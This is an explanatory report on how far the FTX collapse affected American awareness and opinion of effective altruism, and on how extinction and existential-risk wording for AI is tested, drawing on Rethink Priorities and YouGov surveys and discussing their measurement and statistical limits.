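# Public opinion on effective altruism after FTX and on extinction wording for AI risk: what surveys and message tests show

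## Effective altruism, FTX and the vocabulary of AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. One of its best-known donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury later found that he had defrauded its customers and investors of billions of dollars. Many people assumed that the scandal had discredited the movement, and often that it had also discredited talking about artificial intelligence in terms of human extinction and "existential risk", which effective altruists had helped to spread. Polls, membership figures and experiments on wording now provide evidence on these assumptions, though the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

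### The movement and its interest in AI

Scholars at Oxford University formalised effective altruism, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. The movement's introductory web page, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes it as a philosophy and a global network, not a charity. Its followers look for large, neglected problems that extra effort could help solve. Malaria is the standard example. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries are typically willing to spend over $1 million to save a life. By this reasoning, somebody who gives equal weight to people everywhere should send the money abroad. Similar reasoning has led effective altruists to campaign against factory farming, prepare for pandemics and work on AI safety, so two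 people who say they know the movement may have different activities in mind.

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the name in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*, and it caught on among effective altruists. Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be a great many of them, and that some actions today predictably affect how their lives go. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If humanity lasted for 1% of that time, with about as many people in each century as in the recent past, about 10^15 people (a quadrillion) would live in the future. Taken at face value, these figures imply that cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives in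 expectation (10^15 × 10^-6). Many longtermists distrust such arithmetic when the probabilities are very small, but it helps explain why extinction is among their main worries.

Some effective altruists fear that developers will build AI systems more capable than people without knowing how to make those systems do what people want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. People inspired by effective altruism helped to start research groups on it, including one at the University of California, Berkeley, and teams inside the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. People can share this fear without being effective altruists or longtermists, because anyone who thinks that AI might kill everyone within thirty years has reason to worry about the eight billion people already alive. The movement supplied money, staff and vocabulary to the field, but whether the public connects the two is an open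 question.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, a business where customers buy, sell and store digital currencies. It advertised during the Super Bowl, and its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified before Congress and had the endorsement of the quarterback Tom Brady. FTX's collapse caused more than $11 billion in losses. According to the sentencing judge, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

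Bankman-Fried told customers that their money was safe while he transferred it to Alameda, a trading firm he controlled, and spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments. On appeal, he argued that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however firmly he believed that he might return it.

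A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. "After FTX" therefore covers several years of recurring news. A survey from early 2023 can capture reactions to the collapse but not to the trial, which had not yet taken place.

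Bankman-Fried had been an effective altruist as well as a funder of the movement. In late 2022, The Conversation called him "a prominent financial backer of the movement". Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay about a label that critics apply to effective altruism and related movements, describes him as an effective altruist from his time at the trading firm Jane Street. Some effective altruists have argued for taking such highly paid jobs, even at firms with little social value, in order to give the earnings away. Outsiders could therefore connect the fraud with the movement both because it had accepted his money and because its ideas had seemed to explain why he wanted to be rich. Brennan replies that members universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. That may be a fair defence, but it is not evidence that the public heard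 or believed it.

The timing makes any damage from FTX's collapse harder to isolate. In August 2022, three months before the collapse, MacAskill published a book on longtermism that received heavy press coverage and an endorsement from Elon Musk, so the movement was already getting unusual attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and AI became a mainstream news subject within weeks of the collapse.

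### The TESCREAL critique

Other criticisms of the movement do not depend on FTX. In 2023 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism (the enhancement of human beings by technology), extropianism (the settlement of space and the creation of "posthuman" minds), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman machine intelligence), cosmism (a near relative of extropianism), rationalism (a community that tries to reason and decide better), effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with very broad abilities, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises what they think the seven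 share: descent from eugenics through transhumanism, overlapping membership, a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom, discriminatory attitudes reflected in a preoccupation with IQ, and the backing of billionaires, including Bankman-Fried. Gebru and Torres allege that talk of existential danger lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products, concentrate power and escape responsibility for harm to workers and marginalised people. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres attributes two motives to the large technology companies, profit and the TESCREAL ideologies.

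Brennan grants that the label picks out real assumptions, which even people who disagree bitterly about AI tend to share. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these views holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Settling this dispute would not show how ordinary listeners react, because ideas can persuade or repel people whatever their origins.

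### Extinction, existential risk, catastrophe and loss of control

Writers on AI use several terms for the worst outcomes, often as if they were interchangeable. Extinction means that no human beings remain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would survive it. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, however much or little damage follows.

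Suppose a small group uses obedient AI systems to watch and police everyone on Earth, and sets up a brutal dictatorship that never ends. (Brennan also illustrates existential risk with a dystopia like *1984*.) This would be a global catastrophe, and also an existential one because humanity would have lost its prospects for good. It would not be extinction, since people would still be alive, or loss of control, since the AI systems would be doing what their owners wanted. If the regime fell after thirty years and the survivors rebuilt, it would be only a global catastrophe. If the systems stopped obeying the rulers and nobody could ever shut them down, it would also be loss of control.

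These differences matter when researchers compare answers. Every extinction is also a global catastrophe, but many global catastrophes would leave survivors, so a consistent respondent must hold that

P(extinction) ≤ P(global catastrophe).

If a poll finds that fewer people expect AI to cause extinction than expect it to cause a catastrophe, the reason may simply be that extinction is only one kind of catastrophe and therefore less likely. To show that the word "extinction" itself puts people off, a researcher has to describe the same outcome with and without the word, or ask about something other than likelihood, such as support for a policy.

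The best-known public warning about AI uses "extinction", the narrowest of the outcome terms. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up the discussion.

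Pollsters later put this sentence, or something close to it, to the public, and its wording affects what agreement means. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can still agree with it. It also sets AI beside two dangers that most people already take seriously, which could raise agreement by association or lower it if the comparison seems overblown. And it mentions neither effective altruism nor existential risk, so a reader could accept or reject it without thinking of the movement.

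### Two claims that need different evidence

Discussions of FTX and AI risk tend to conflate the claim that FTX damaged effective altruism's public reputation with the claim that expressions such as "existential risk" put people off.

Either the reputation claim or the wording claim could be true without the other. Someone might follow the trial, conclude that effective altruism is a cover for fraud, and still agree with a Turing Award winner's warning about extinction, without knowing that the movement ever took an interest in the subject. Someone else might be put off by the wording for reasons unrelated to FTX. "Existential" is abstract and may suggest philosophy before it suggests danger, and extinction by machine can sound like a film plot. People could have reacted this way in 2021, before FTX collapsed, and someone who has never heard of Bankman-Fried could react this way today.

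FTX could have damaged the vocabulary of AI risk only among people who have heard of the fraud, know that the culprit was an effective altruist, associate the words with effective altruism, and think worse of the words as a result. Surveys find that few people know the movement, so probably few meet the second and third conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that half the public has heard of the fraud, a fifth of those people know of its link to the movement, and half of those connect the movement with the words. Then at most 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5% of the public, would think worse of the words because of FTX. If each of them rated a phrase one full point lower on a five-point scale, the national average would fall by 0.05 points. With ratings that typically vary by about one point around the average, a pollster would need over 6,000 respondents in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance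 of detecting the drop. An ordinary poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people would probably miss it. A null result from such a poll therefore rules out a large public reaction but not a strong reaction in a small group.

The best evidence for the reputation claim would come from polls that put the same questions to comparable samples before and after November 2022. Without a measurement from before the collapse, we can't tell whether a low rating is new. Even with one, the book or the arrival of ChatGPT could explain a change instead of FTX. The other main source is behavioural data, such as donations, newsletter sign-ups, event attendance, and the number of people who join or leave. What people did is better evidence than what they told an interviewer, but these data mostly cover people who were already close to the movement. Donations can also fall for reasons unrelated to opinion, such as a donor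 going bankrupt.

Testing the claim about wording requires experiments. In a framing experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different wordings and compare their answers. If the average difference is too large to be chance, they can attribute it to the wording without needing a survey from before 2022 for comparison. In a forced-choice message test, people see several messages at once and pick the most and least compelling. This separates messages that would all score "fairly convincing" if rated one at a time, but it only ranks them. The winner may be the best of a weak set, and picking a message doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. Experiments can also help test the reputation claim by reminding a random half of respondents about FTX before asking about effective altruism. This measures how the news affects people who receive it, but not how many had already heard it.

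Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, sought funding to test the movement's vocabulary in Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*. Its researchers complained that debates about these terms had long rested largely on speculation about what would persuade people. They planned one set of experiments to compare the name "effective altruism" with alternatives such as "high impact giving", and another to compare "longtermism", "existential risk", "existential security" and specific dangers. They added that finding no difference would be useful, since it could stop people wasting effort on the choice.

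The survey team had run the first of these studies by August 2024. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, covered the rest of the project's budget, so the movement was in effect paying for research on how it comes across. This gives the team's clients a reason to want accurate results, but it also means that outsiders do not see all of them. More than 80% of the team's earlier projects were private commissions, and it cannot share many of these, including many of its message tests for effective altruist organisations.

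## How many people have heard of effective altruism

In polls that simply ask Americans whether they know of effective altruism, between 12% and 28% say yes. When Rethink Priorities asks those who say yes to explain what it is, only about 1% or 2% of the public can do so. Most of the gap comes from people who say they know of effective altruism but have probably never heard of it, and it matters a good deal for how far any damage could have spread.

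### How Rethink Priorities measures awareness

Rethink Priorities first surveyed the general public in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes how the researchers recruited 6,130 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to tick which of twenty terms they had heard of. The list contained "effective altruism" and nineteen unrelated terms, including evidence-based medicine, molecular gastronomy and the Barbizon school of art, which kept respondents from working out what the survey was about. The researchers didn't introduce effective altruism as a philosophy or a social movement, because people could have used the hint to make up a definition later.

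Respondents who ticked effective altruism then chose one of four answers, from not having heard of it after all to having a thorough understanding of it. They explained in a sentence or two what they took the term to mean, and said where they had come across it. One coder sorted the explanations, and a second reviewed and amended the results. Neither could see the respondents' age, sex or other personal details.

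The coders applied two standards, one stringent and one permissive. To pass the stringent standard, a respondent had to give an answer that someone unfamiliar with effective altruism would be very unlikely to give, such as a description of using evidence and reason to do the most good with one's donations or career. Mentioning the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire the movement, also counted in a respondent's favour. Under the permissive standard, the coders also accepted vaguer answers, such as "doing as much good as possible", if they thought the respondent had probably encountered the idea. Neither standard required a correct answer. Somebody who thought that effective altruism was only about running randomised trials of charities could still pass, because people are unlikely to make that mistake without having heard of the movement.

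About 19% of American adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism. Only 6.7% passed the permissive standard, and 2.6% the stringent one.

Both standards miss some people who have heard of effective altruism and count some who haven't. People who have forgotten what it is, or never understood it, fail. Others pass by guessing. Many respondents wrote a fairly accurate definition ("finding the most effective ways to help others") but admitted that they had just combined the meanings of the two words. Respondents could also look the term up.

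One of the nineteen other terms let the researchers check for this. "Gastronomic realism" is a real but very obscure term from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, and only 2.8% of the sample said they had heard of it. The figure rose to 8.2% among people who passed the permissive standard for effective altruism and 10.4% among those who passed the stringent one. Some of these people probably tick terms freely and then search for a definition when asked for one. People who know about effective altruism may also know more philosophy than most, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Removing everyone who claimed to know gastronomic realism would cut both estimates by roughly a tenth. Rethink Priorities concluded that even its coded figures were probably too high.

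The researchers also had to turn a sample of Prolific users into an estimate for the whole country. They modelled how answers varied with state, education, sex, income, race, age and party, then combined the results according to each group's share of the American population. A simpler weighting method gave almost identical numbers. But neither method can correct for unmeasured differences. For instance, if people who sign up for online studies are more curious than others of the same age and education, the estimate will be too high.

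### The figures from 2022 to 2025

Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise in October 2023, as Sam Bankman-Fried's trial began, and then added it to Pulse, a large recurring survey of American attitudes to charity and related causes.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Claimed awareness | Permissive | Stringent | Claimed to know an invented term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% | no invented term on the list |
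| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | 3% | about 1% | over 12% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% | 8% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less | 8% |

The table's sharp drop in knowledge of effective altruism after FTX collapsed is probably due to a change in measurement, because a year of front-page news is unlikely to have made the movement less known. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 survey, describes the same two standards but several new rules. Respondents came from a different supplier, CloudResearch. The survey asked only people who claimed at least a basic understanding of effective altruism to explain it, whereas the 2022 survey asked everyone who had ticked the term. The researchers excluded explanations copied or lightly reworded from the internet. One human coder and a language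 model, Claude Sonnet, assessed the explanations, and the team reviewed the cases where the two disagreed.

Most of these rules would lower the figures, but the Pulse surveys' rule on scandals would raise them. A respondent who mentions a scandal connected with effective altruism meets the surveys' stringent standard for awareness. Someone who knows only that the FTX fraudster belonged to the movement therefore counts as aware, which is appropriate if the purpose is to trace the effects of FTX.

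The surveys changed too much between 2022 and 2024 for the difference between their figures to show a trend, but the results still make a doubling of awareness after FTX look unlikely. If awareness had doubled, 5.2% of adults would now pass the stringent standard as the coders applied it in 2022. For the new surveys to find only about 1%, the new procedure would have to reject four out of every five of these people. The gastronomic realism check suggested that about one in ten of the original passes was suspect, which is far too few to explain the gap. A new supplier could account for part of it. A smaller rise, say from 2.6% to 3%, could easily have gone unnoticed.

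The 2024 and 2025 surveys are easier to compare, and *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2025) found no reliable change between them. But the comparison could have missed a fairly big change. With two samples of about 5,000 and a starting level of 1%, awareness would have to rise to about 1.6% to give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and weighting the answers raises that threshold somewhat. In a country with roughly 260 million adults, an extra 0.6 percentage points is over 1.5 million people. Both surveys also took place well after FTX's collapse, so their agreement shows only that awareness had settled by then.

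Finer estimates are harder to make because so few respondents had heard of effective altruism. In discussion of *Pulse 2024*, the researchers reported that, out of nearly 5,000 respondents, 39 passed the stringent standard and another 34 passed only the permissive one. If the sample had happened to include one more group of well-informed people, the estimate could have changed noticeably.

All of these figures are for the United States, and the latest are from spring 2025, before Bankman-Fried lost his appeal. The percentages may differ in other countries, since FTX had customers around the world and effective altruism began largely in Britain.

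### YouGov's 22%

The polling company YouGov (2023) interviewed 1,000 adult US citizens between 4 and 10 October 2023 and found that 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism, 61% said they were not, and 17% were unsure. Among those who were familiar with it, 81% approved. If these numbers were right, about 55 million Americans would know the movement and most of them would approve of it, a year after FTX, the exchange of its most famous donor, went bankrupt.

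Rethink Priorities ran its own survey in the same week, on 6 October, and replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* that the YouGov figure was "exceptionally unlikely to be true". The two organisations did not differ much on how many people claim to know the term. Rethink Priorities estimated that 16% would claim to have heard of it (between 13% and 20%), and in 2022 it had found 19%. But Rethink Priorities also asked people to explain the term, which YouGov did not, and its estimate fell to 3% (between 1.7% and 4.4%) on the permissive standard and about 1% on the stringent one. By those rates, of the 220 or so people who told YouGov that they were familiar with effective altruism, perhaps 10 to 30 could have described it.

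YouGov's wording probably raised its figure a little further. It asked "Are you familiar with effective altruism?", and some people tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions about a single item. Asking people to tick the terms they know on a long list doesn't create the same pressure to say yes.

People who haven't heard of effective altruism may say they have for several reasons, most of them innocent. They like to seem informed, and they lean towards yes when unsure. They recognise the words "effective" and "altruism" and mistake this for recognising the phrase, or they think it is enough to be able to work out the meaning, even when the instructions say otherwise. Rethink Priorities also noticed that many respondents confuse the movement with ideas from biology, such as reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others that may later return the favour.

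The 81% has a different problem, which is that YouGov told respondents that effective altruism means using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources before asking whether they approved of it. Two-thirds of the whole sample also approved. That definition is hard to object to, so approving of it reveals little about anyone's opinion of the movement itself.

YouGov's data is still useful because the company had asked about familiarity before. YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022) reports interviews from 18 to 21 November 2022, within days of the collapse, in which 28% said they were familiar with effective altruism. Familiarity fell by six points over the next eleven months, during which Bankman-Fried was arrested, charged and brought to trial. The drop is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Most of those who said yes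 had probably never known about effective altruism, so the drop doesn't mean that 15 million people forgot about it. But if large numbers of Americans had been learning what the movement was from the scandal, the figure should have risen.

### Why subtracting the false claims is not enough

In the 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked respondents whether they had heard of "Globally neutral advocacy", an invented term that returned no Google results as an exact phrase. Like "effective altruism", it combines ordinary words into a phrase that seems meaningful. More than 12% of respondents said they had heard of it. In both Pulse surveys, 8% did, even after the researchers had removed people who repeatedly ticked fake items.

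Claimed awareness of effective altruism in the table fell from 16% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Claimed awareness of the lure fell by about as much, from a little over 12% to 8%. Because the lure is a made-up term, its decline can't be due to people forgetting it. Both declines therefore look like a change in how freely respondents ticked boxes, perhaps because the two years' respondents came from different panels.

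It is tempting to use the lure as a correction. If 12% claim to know effective altruism and 8% claim to know a term that doesn't exist, then perhaps the remaining 4% are genuine. Slightly more carefully, let *a* be the share of people who really have heard of effective altruism and *f* the share of everyone else who claim to have heard of it anyway. Then

claimed awareness = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

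If 12% of people claim to have heard of effective altruism and *f* is 8%, then *a* is about 4.3%, at least twice the permissive estimate.

This correction is unreliable because it assumes that people falsely claim to have heard of effective altruism exactly as often as they falsely claim to have heard of globally neutral advocacy. Applying it to other terms gives implausible results. Only 5% of people claim to have heard of longtermism, so subtracting 8% would leave minus 3%. For "effective giving", the practice of choosing charities by how much good they do per dollar, 21% claim to have heard of it, and subtraction would leave 13%, or more than thirty million adults. Yet in the 2024 survey only two respondents said they had used a charity evaluator that specialises in effective giving. The people who claimed to have heard of effective giving probably recognised the two ordinary words rather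 than the practice.

So the rate at which people falsely claim to have heard of a term depends on how familiar it sounds. "Longtermism" is an unusual word, and people are less willing to bluff about it. "Effective altruism" sounds more familiar than "globally neutral advocacy", and the use of "altruism" in biology adds to the confusion. If 1.5% of adults really know effective altruism, the rate of false claims, *f*, would only have to be 10.7% instead of 8% to close the gap.

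The written explanations are better evidence because using them doesn't require guessing *f*, but they measure something narrower than having heard the name. The Pulse surveys don't count someone who remembers "effective altruism" from a headline but says he doesn't know what it means. In 2023, Rethink Priorities also showed part of its sample the term with its definition and asked which they already knew. About 15% claimed to know the term, with or without the ideas, and 5% claimed to know both. These are also only claims, and seeing the definition could have prompted real or false memories. My best estimate is that 1% or 2% of American adults know roughly what effective altruism is, and that an unknown but probably small number more have come across the name but remember nothing about it.

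### FTX is better known than the movement

The Pulse surveys also asked people to tick the organisations and public figures they had heard of. Elsey and Moss report that in 2025, 16% ticked FTX, down three points from the year before, and 20% ticked Sam Bankman-Fried, down two points, as one would expect when a scandal recedes. Over the same period, recognition of OpenAI rose seven points to 62%.

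YouGov's figures for the scandal are much higher. In November 2022, 59% of Americans had heard at least a little about the bankruptcy of FTX, and in October 2023, 52% had heard at least a little about the trial. The difference is probably partly because the Pulse surveys came later. YouGov also asked about a cryptocurrency exchange's bankruptcy or a fraud trial, which may remind people of a story whose names they have forgotten, while the Pulse questions give only the names. Either way, far more people know of the fraud than can describe effective altruism.

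The movement's own leaders are almost unknown. About 1% to 2% of respondents said they had heard of William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, and about as many said the same of Jim Spacer, a made-up person. MacAskill's figure was 2.1% in April 2022, before his book on longtermism and its publicity, so neither the book nor FTX seems to have made him a public figure. More people had heard of Singer, at 11.2% in 2022, and Sam Harris, a podcaster who has often promoted effective altruism, at 12% in 2025. But most people who know Harris presumably do so for other reasons.

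Far fewer people have heard of organisations associated with effective altruism than of the best-known charities. In 2025, 63% said they had heard of Doctors Without Borders and 59% of the Gates Foundation, compared with 6% for GiveWell, 4% for Open Philanthropy, under 3% for Giving What We Can (which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income) and about 1% for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. These figures are self-reported and mostly unchecked. In 2024, surprisingly many people said they had heard of The Humane League, an animal charity associated with the movement. Readers suspected that respondents were thinking of the Humane Society, and the researchers agreed.

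None of these surveys directly asked whether people connect effective altruism with FTX, though the number who do would matter most for the movement's reputation. *Pulse 2024* reports that nine of 4,890 respondents (about 0.2%) alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. That is certainly too low as an estimate of everyone who knows of the connection, because people who had something else to say had no reason to bring it up. The permissive figure gives a rough ceiling. If only 1% or 2% of adults can say what effective altruism is, then not many more than that can hold the fraud against it, however many have heard of the fraud. The exceptions would be people who remember that Bankman-Fried belonged to some philosophical movement and think badly of it, but can't describe it.

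Fewer people say they know of longtermism than of effective altruism, so it has even less of a public reputation to damage. The share who say they know of it did not reliably change between the two Pulse surveys. People may like or dislike the word when they see it, but very few can have had an opinion of it before being surveyed.

None of these polls included TESCREAL, the critics' label for effective altruism and six related movements. YouGov's *Familiarity with Terms* (2024) surveyed 1,164 adults on thirty contested political and academic terms, from "woke" (which 12% had never heard of) to "BIPOC" (55%), but left out TESCREAL, effective altruism and longtermism. People usually meet TESCREAL in arguments about effective altruism and AI, so I would guess that fewer know it than know effective altruism.

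### Who has heard of effective altruism

Awareness rises steeply with education. Under the permissive standard in 2022, 3.7% of people whose education ended with high school had heard of effective altruism, compared with 9.2% of college graduates and 11.7% of people with a graduate degree. Awareness also rises with income, even among people with the same level of education. These percentages would be lower under the later coding rules, but the 2025 survey found the same ordering.

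Men are more likely than women to be aware of effective altruism. The gap was modest in 2022, when 7.6% of men and 5.8% of women were aware of it. In 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to be aware, but the size of that gap is uncertain because so few respondents were aware that year. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to be aware in 2022 (4.3% compared with 7.2%), and the difference had narrowed somewhat by 2025.

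Most effective altruists are young. Older people also hear about the movement, but fewer of them join. In 2022, people aged 18 to 24 were somewhat less likely to have heard of effective altruism than people aged 25 to 44. The median age of those who had heard of it was 37, ten years above the median for American members of the movement. In 2025, awareness again peaked between 25 and 45, and it was lowest among people over 65.

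The highest figures come from selective universities. In 2022, 7.9% of students at the fifty top-ranked American universities passed the permissive standard and 4.1% the stringent one, compared with 7% and 2.8% of students in general. Rethink Priorities compares this with a survey at New York University by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who found 10.6% and 7.4% using similar but looser coding. In both surveys, about four in ten students said they had heard of effective altruism, so false claims are common among students too. For the 2025 survey, Elsey and Moss narrowed the group to the twenty highest-ranked American universities and five others, including Oxford and Cambridge. People who had attended one of these were more likely to know of effective altruism than other university attendees, and the difference was statistically significant.

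Separate work by Rethink Priorities suggests that awareness at elite American universities may average over 10%, several times the national level. People in such circles could therefore overestimate how many people have heard of effective altruism and know what happened to its most famous donor. Rethink Priorities also expects above-average awareness among young people working in Silicon Valley, but a national sample of five thousand includes too few of them to measure it.

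## What people think of effective altruism and whether FTX changed it

Rethink Priorities found, both before and after FTX collapsed, that most Americans who know of effective altruism think well of it. Those who have also heard of FTX like the movement noticeably less. Even a large survey includes so few people who know of the movement that researchers could easily miss a moderate fall in its reputation.

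### Opinion among people who know the movement

Rethink Priorities asked Americans how they felt about effective altruism in 2022, before FTX collapsed, and again in early 2023. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) summarises the results. It was written by Ben West, then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and conferences. Among people who knew of the movement, attitudes stayed positive after the collapse and may have improved. About 99% of them did not mention FTX.

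The improvement may be chance, since it would be odd for a huge fraud to make people like the movement more, and West gave no averages to show how large the improvement was. William MacAskill's book and its publicity may also have raised opinion in the summer of 2022 before FTX lowered it in the winter, in which case the two surveys would show little net change even though the scandal did harm. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that Rethink Priorities' surveys still found mostly positive attitudes in late 2023, however strictly the researchers defined awareness.

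The percentages come from the 2024 and 2025 Pulse surveys. The last two rows of the table show how people who had not heard of effective altruism reacted to a short description of it.

| Survey | Respondents | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | aware, stringent standard | 51% | 38% |
| 2024 | aware, permissive standard | 70% | 22% |
| 2025 | aware, both standards | 65–70% | 20–28% |
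| 2024 | new to the movement | 64% | 9% |
| 2025 | new to the movement | 57% | 7% |

Among people who met the stringent standard, the positive share seems to have risen from 51% to at least 65% in little more than six months. But only 39 people met that standard in 2024, so each accounted for about 2.6 percentage points, and five or six people with different opinions could explain the whole rise. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two years.

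### How large a change the surveys could miss

In 2024, 73 respondents passed the permissive standard. Suppose that a second survey also reaches 73 such people. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the smallest shift in the average rating that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2/73) ≈ 0.46 standard deviations.

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. On a seven-point scale it might be 1.7 points, in which case the average would have to move by about 0.8 points for the survey to detect a change. In percentages, the positive share would have to fall from 70% to about 47%, or the negative share would have to rise from 22% to about 44%. Smaller changes would probably go undetected. For the 39 people who passed the stringent standard, the smallest detectable change rises to 0.63 standard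 deviations, and weighting the answers raises both limits slightly.

To detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which would still be worth knowing about, researchers would need nearly 400 people aware of effective altruism in each survey. Only about 1.5% of respondents qualify, so each survey would have to question about 26,000 adults.

The survey from before the collapse had a larger group, about 400 people, based on the permissive share that Rethink Priorities reported for April 2022. Comparing them with the 73 people from 2024 would lower the limit to about 0.36 standard deviations. But the coding rules changed between the surveys, so the two groups would contain different kinds of people, and a difference in their opinions might only reflect the change in coding.

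### Ratings by people who have heard of FTX

Researchers can also compare people who have heard of FTX with people who haven't. In early 2023, among those who knew of effective altruism, the people who also knew of FTX rated the movement 1.5 standard deviations lower on average (d = −1.5). This implies that if we drew one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't heard of FTX would give the higher rating about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. However, West warned that the uncertainty was large, and small groups often produce exaggerated differences.

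All nine people who alluded to FTX in the 2024 survey felt negative about effective altruism. According to *Pulse 2024*, they made up more than half of everyone who knew the movement and disliked it. A year earlier, West had guessed that negative reactions would come less often from FTX than from the movement's perceived ties to the technology industry or its advice to take highly paid jobs and give the money away. The nine responses suggest otherwise, but they are very few, and the survey asked people what effective altruism was, not why they disliked it.

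The 2025 comparison is the most informative because the researchers sorted people by whether they had ticked FTX on a list, so respondents didn't need to bring up the scandal themselves. Among respondents who passed the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not (p = .008). Under the permissive standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5 (p = .01). If knowing of FTX had nothing to do with people's ratings, a gap at least as large as the first would arise by chance about eight times in a thousand. The two results are not independent, because everyone who passed the stringent standard is in both comparisons.

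Rethink Priorities describes some of the answers as "slightly" or "very" positive, which suggests a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. If so, people who had heard of both FTX and effective altruism were still slightly favourable to the movement on average. The nine respondents from 2024 were much harsher, but they were people who thought of FTX as soon as someone asked them about effective altruism.

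### Why the gap doesn't prove that FTX caused it

These are all correlations, and something other than FTX could have produced them. Rethink Priorities notes that people who cited the scandal may have already disliked effective altruism and welcomed a concrete example. Someone who thought in 2021 that the movement was a way for rich people to feel good about themselves would also have remembered FTX better than most.

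People who have heard of FTX probably follow financial and technology news more closely than other people do, so they are more likely to have read other criticism of effective altruism, including attacks on its billionaire donors and its interest in AI. They might have rated the movement lower than others did even if FTX had been an honest business.

Guessing could also widen the gap. People who pass the awareness tests by guessing will tend to give high ratings, because doing good effectively sounds good. If they are also less likely to have heard of FTX, they raise the average rating of the group that hasn't heard of it. In that case, the gap should be smaller under the stringent standard, which should let through fewer guessers, but it was slightly larger (1.2 points instead of 1.0).

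The stringent standard has its own bias toward critics, though, because a mention of the scandal is enough to pass it. Someone who remembers only the fraud passes, while someone who remembers only that effective altruists try to do a lot of good meets only the permissive standard.

In the published 2024 figures, the nine people who mentioned FTX account for most of the difference between the stringent and permissive standards. Of the 39 people who passed the stringent standard, 38%, or about 15, were negative. Without those nine, about 6 of the remaining 30 (20%) would be negative and about two-thirds would be positive, which is close to the result for the permissive group. These counts are rough because weighting may have affected the percentages. The nine people's opinions still belong in any estimate of the movement's reputation.

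It would take a different study to find out whether people like effective altruism less as they learn more about it. One reader of the 2024 results understandably concluded that they do, but the researchers replied in the discussion of *Pulse 2024* that the standards measure only how confident a coder can be that somebody has come across the movement, not how much that person knows about it.

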